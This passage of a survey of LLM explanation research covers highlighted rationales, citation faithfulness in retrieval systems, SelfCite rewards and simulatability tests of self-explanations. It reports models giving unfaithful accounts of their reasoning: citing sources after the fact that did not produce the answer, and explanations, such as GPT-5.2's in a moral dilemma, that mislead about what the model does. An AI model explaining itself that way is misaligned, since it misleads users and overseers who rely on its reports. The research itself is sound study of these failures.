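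For longer passages, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, used the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If a beer review contains "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and the model quotes it as "a pleasant amber color", the whole quote matches because all its characters occur in the review in the same order. If the model instead writes "a lovely amber color", the last four letters of "lovely" still match letters in "very pleasant ruby", even though the word isn't in the review. Character matching can therefore give a paraphrase some credit as a quotation.

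Saha and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the people who judge search results. They used two collections of Wikipedia articles, from 2009 and 2010, in which people had highlighted all the text relevant to a query and nothing else. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini the same task, with six worked examples in the prompt. The table gives results for the 4,858 relevant articles in the 2009 collection.

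| Model | Example articles in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Very short | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Longer | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Very short | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Longer | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Llama and GPT-4.1-mini both tended to select too much text. With the longer examples in the prompt, Llama highlighted more than half of the article in 80.7% of cases. The examples affected how much text a model selected. With longer examples, GPT-4.1-mini found more of the relevant text but also included more irrelevant text. A user who lets the model decide the rationale's length may therefore still influence it through the prompt.

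Precision was lowest when only a small part of a long article was relevant, and also lower when the relevant text was spread over several passages. Saha and colleagues gave a third model, GPT-4o-mini, cases in which neither of the first two had achieved a precision above 0.2. Its best precision on the 2009 cases rose from 0.25 to 0.34 when the examples came from queries whose relevant passages made up little of each article. GPT-4o-mini's advantage over the other two models is partly an artefact, because the cases were chosen for those models' failures, but the gain from better examples doesn't have this problem.

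GPT-4.1-mini mostly copied its text faithfully. For the 2009 collection, 70% of its outputs had fewer than ten characters that did not match the article. Saha and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing was not a significant concern in these experiments, although about 11% of the outputs had at least 100 unmatched characters, and character matching can miss some paraphrases. They also report a preliminary finding that detailed step-by-step instructions encouraged models to paraphrase instead of quoting.

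The study measures agreement with people and gives little evidence of why a model judged an article relevant. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini identified only 61% of the relevant articles in the 2009 collection. But Saha and colleagues asked it for relevant passages from all of them, so it often had to supply evidence for a judgment it had not made.

### Self-explanations, human rationales and importance scores

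In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tied the evidence more closely to the model's own answer. They asked four models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) to classify a text. If a model's answer was correct, they asked it to list the words or passages that supported that answer.

The tasks were to classify sentences from film reviews, to find signs of forced labour in news articles, and to check claims about climate change against five excerpts from Wikipedia. For the climate claims, the models marked the evidence before giving an overall verdict. The table shows the range across the four models, with agreement measured by Cohen's κ.

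| Task | Average length (tokens) | Task F1 | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | 21 | 0.98–1.00 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
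| Climate claims | 200 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.12–0.24 |

Brandl and Eberle conclude that agreement depends strongly on text length and task complexity. Complexity seems to matter more. The four forced-labour tasks use the same collection of articles, yet agreement was much higher for overtime and violence, which have telltale words such as "hours" and "sexual", than for the other two. The climate texts are about a fifth as long as the articles, but agreement on them was among the lowest. People also found the climate evidence hard to mark, and the average κ between pairs of annotators was only 0.36.

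When the film reviews were translated, Mistral's agreement with people fell to 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, although its F1 score for classifying the reviews was still at least 96%.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the selected words step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They compared the self-explanations with human rationales and with two kinds of importance score, the gradient multiplied by the input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the input tokens.

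Brandl and Eberle's curves fell most steeply at first for the self-explanations, but this depended on the order of masking. A self-explanation is an unordered list, so they used a greedy search, which repeatedly masked the listed words whose removal hurt the correct answer most. When they masked the same words in random order, the effect was weaker and the sharp early fall disappeared.

The search makes the comparison with LRP and gradients unfair, because those methods were tested with their own rankings. The earlier work on searching for rationales showed that an ordering chosen by its effect on the model will do well on a test of that effect. The comparison with human rationales is fairer, since they went through the same search. The models' own selections were at least as faithful as the human rationales overall, particularly for the first 10% of tokens masked.

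LRP and gradient scores had another disadvantage because they often gave the most weight to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. In the news articles, they also gave high weight to source labels, dates and words such as "Reuters". The model may need these tokens to process the text, but a reader learns little about the evidence from them. A fairer test would rank only the words of the article and use the same search for every method.

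An earlier study, *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024), found that importance scores generally agreed better with human rationales than prompted explanations did, especially after fine-tuning. It acknowledges that larger models might follow the instructions better.

### Citations that support an answer and citations that produced it

A language model can quote good evidence for an answer without having used that evidence to reach it. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) gave a language model two texts and the correct label for the relationship between them, then asked it to mark the relevant spans. Its selections had an intersection over union of 69% with spans that people had marked. The model could therefore find convincing evidence for the label without having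 to work out the label itself.

The same thing can happen when a model supplies the conclusion from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents and have a language model use them to answer a question with citations. In one example, the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model reads the answer in the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knows the answer and then looks for a document that agrees, it may produce the same citation. The paper calls this search for support after the fact post-rationalisation. A model that matches words carelessly might even cite the document about nightlife.

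They define a citation as faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness. If a model misreads a document and cites it for the resulting error, the citation correctly identifies the source of the answer, but it isn't faithful by this definition because the document doesn't support the statement.

Their experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to give answers with citations. It had four steps:

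1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and record its answer and citations.
2. Take a short statement for which the model cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage among the sources.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The added words contain no factual claim, so Wallat and colleagues treat a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation. The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the words were added to a random passage, 57% when they were added to a passage it had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% when they were added to a passage it had cited for something else.

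Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. But that figure is how often the model cited passages altered to attract a citation, and ordinary citations may be unfaithful more or less often. The added words may also look like support in a passage on the right topic. If a passage about penguin sizes ends with "Emperor penguin", a reader might take that as the answer too. The model cited random passages much less often, which suggests that it was doing more than matching words.

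The test also assumes that adding the words doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. They tested only one model, which is now old, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. The experiment does show that a correct citation alone doesn't prove the model used the source.

### SelfCite: rewarding citations that affect the answer

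*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the causal effect of a source to train a model to cite. The model writes an answer one statement at a time and lists the numbers of the cited sentences after each statement. To score a citation, a program removes either the cited sentences or everything else from the input and measures how the probability of the same statement changes.

Let r be the statement, C all the source text and E the cited sentences. The two scores are

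Prob-Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Prob-Hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Prob-Drop corresponds to ERASER's comprehensiveness, and Prob-Hold to its sufficiency with the sign reversed, so higher is better for both. Their sum is the reward:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The probability given the full text cancels out, as it does when sufficiency is subtracted from comprehensiveness, so the program needs to run the model only on the two shortened texts to calculate the reward.

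Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.20 with the full text, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.16 with only those sentences. With natural logarithms, Prob-Drop is 2.30, Prob-Hold is −0.22 and the reward is 2.08. ERASER's comprehensiveness score would be 0.18 and its sufficiency score 0.04.

The logarithm matters because SelfCite compares probabilities of a whole statement, whereas ERASER compares probabilities of a class. A statement's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is usually tiny. If all three values were a thousand times smaller, comprehensiveness would fall to 0.00018, but the reward would still be 2.08.

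Chuang and colleagues first used the reward without any training. After the model had written its answer, they sampled ten alternative citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average, and kept the one with the highest reward. They left the statements unchanged and excluded citations longer than 384 tokens, unless the citation was a single sentence.

The starting model was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to cite. The table compares several ways of choosing among the same candidates on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from more than one document. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The lengths are averages over all five datasets in the benchmark.

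| Citation chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original citation | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Most probable | 62.7 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Longest | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest Prob-Drop | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Highest Prob-Hold | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Highest combined reward | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |

Citing as much as possible raised recall but lowered precision. The combined reward raised both and made citations only slightly longer. Each half of the reward helped by itself, but less than the combination did.

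Chuang and colleagues then trained the model to produce such citations directly. Using 2,000 questions, they paired each original response with a version that made the same statements but had the highest-reward citations. They labeled this version as preferred and the original as rejected. The training method, SimPO, makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

The preferred citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to write longer citations instead of better ones. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths were equal. With this correction, F1 on HotpotQA rose from the starting model's 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew to 152.9 tokens. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lowered F1 to 64.4 and raised the average length to 195.2 tokens.

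Across all five datasets, F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1 with both. Training hardly changed the correctness of the answers. To avoid human and commercial annotations entirely, Chuang and colleagues also used examples from ContextCite to teach an ordinary Llama model to cite. ContextCite estimates each sentence's importance by deleting random sets of sentences. This model scored 65.7, and SelfCite raised its score to 71.5.

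The reward measures whether the cited sentences made the model's statement more probable, while in the evaluation GPT-4o judges whether they support the statement. The gains therefore show that a causal test helps to find supporting evidence, but they don't directly measure whether the citations became more faithful. In one example, a citation containing all three correct sentences received a reward of 0.578, only slightly higher than the 0.547 for a citation that omitted one of them and included a wrong one.

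The reward is also less useful when a model knows the answer without reading the text. If the model would write that Berlin is the capital of Germany no matter which sentences it received, every candidate citation has a reward close to zero. The program still picks the candidate with the highest reward, and that citation may look good.

### Whether deletion tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that deletion tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Besides the problems of memorised answers and unnatural inputs, they object that language models can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence about the deleted words. Small changes in wording or punctuation can also alter an answer, and asking for an explanation can affect how accurately a model performs a task.

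These objections are strongest against tests that compare one generated answer with another. SelfCite avoids the randomness of sampling by comparing probabilities, although these still depend on the exact wording. Repeating a test, or comparing the named words with random words as Basu and Chakraborty do, can show how much of a change is noise.

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about self-explanations, arguing that a model has no access to information about how it produced its answer. It writes the explanation by the same process as the answer. They propose treating self-explanations as arguments that people can examine, and judging them partly by whether they help people act well. In medicine, for example, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation,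 so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that deletes nothing. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once with and once without its explanation of the first. The score is

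(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 0.30. The tested models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations raised the score by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, contrary to the claim that they have no access to their own decision process. But the difference is small, and most of the benefit came from information another model could also supply.

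They also measured how much inconsistent answers lower the score. An observer who always knew a model's most likely answer could not score 1, because the model sometimes gives a different one. For Qwen3 32B, such an observer could score at most 0.78, but the model's explanations scored 0.36, so randomness accounted for only part of the shortfall.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

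These explanations were free text, so the results may not apply to quotations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared free-text explanations with extracted evidence, using 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Another model, GPT-5-mini, predicted how the tested model would answer the second question, with or without an explanation of that model's answer to the first. The table shows the range of improvement in exactly correct predictions for the three tested models.

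| Explanation | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important word, found by altering the input | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, found by altering the input | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's explanation written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

On this test, a sentence found by altering the input was more useful than an explanation the model wrote afterwards. This is a reason not to abandon such methods for language models. The size of a rationale also mattered a lot, since a single word hardly helped.

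The models' reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The advantage of extracted sentences is also less certain than the table suggests. When Hong and Roth ran a second test, training smaller models to imitate the original ones with or without their explanations, only the reasoning written before the answer helped consistently.

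Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, edit the text instead of deleting parts of it. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on ERASER's test sets for film reviews and e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, made the smallest edit it expected to reverse its answer, and then classified the edited version. Changing "dull" to "engaging" leaves a normal sentence, so editing avoids much of the problem with fragments.

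Larger models were far better at making edits that reversed the answer. With the simplest prompt, the 1-billion-parameter Llama did this for 3% of film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter one for 82%. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence.

In another version, which tests extractive self-explanations directly, the models first listed the words that had caused their answer and could then edit only those words. The edits usually overlapped more with human rationales, but Kalyvas and colleagues report that faithfulness did not consistently improve. Compared with the simplest prompt, listing the words first raised the share of reversed answers in 11 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in nine. It lowered the share on both datasets for the three largest Qwen models, including a fall from 94% to 83% on film reviews for the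 72-billion-parameter model.

An edit that changes a model's answer does not prove that the original words caused the original answer. If a model calls a review negative because of a director's name, replacing "dull" with "brilliant" might still change its answer to "positive", even though "dull" played no part in the first decision.
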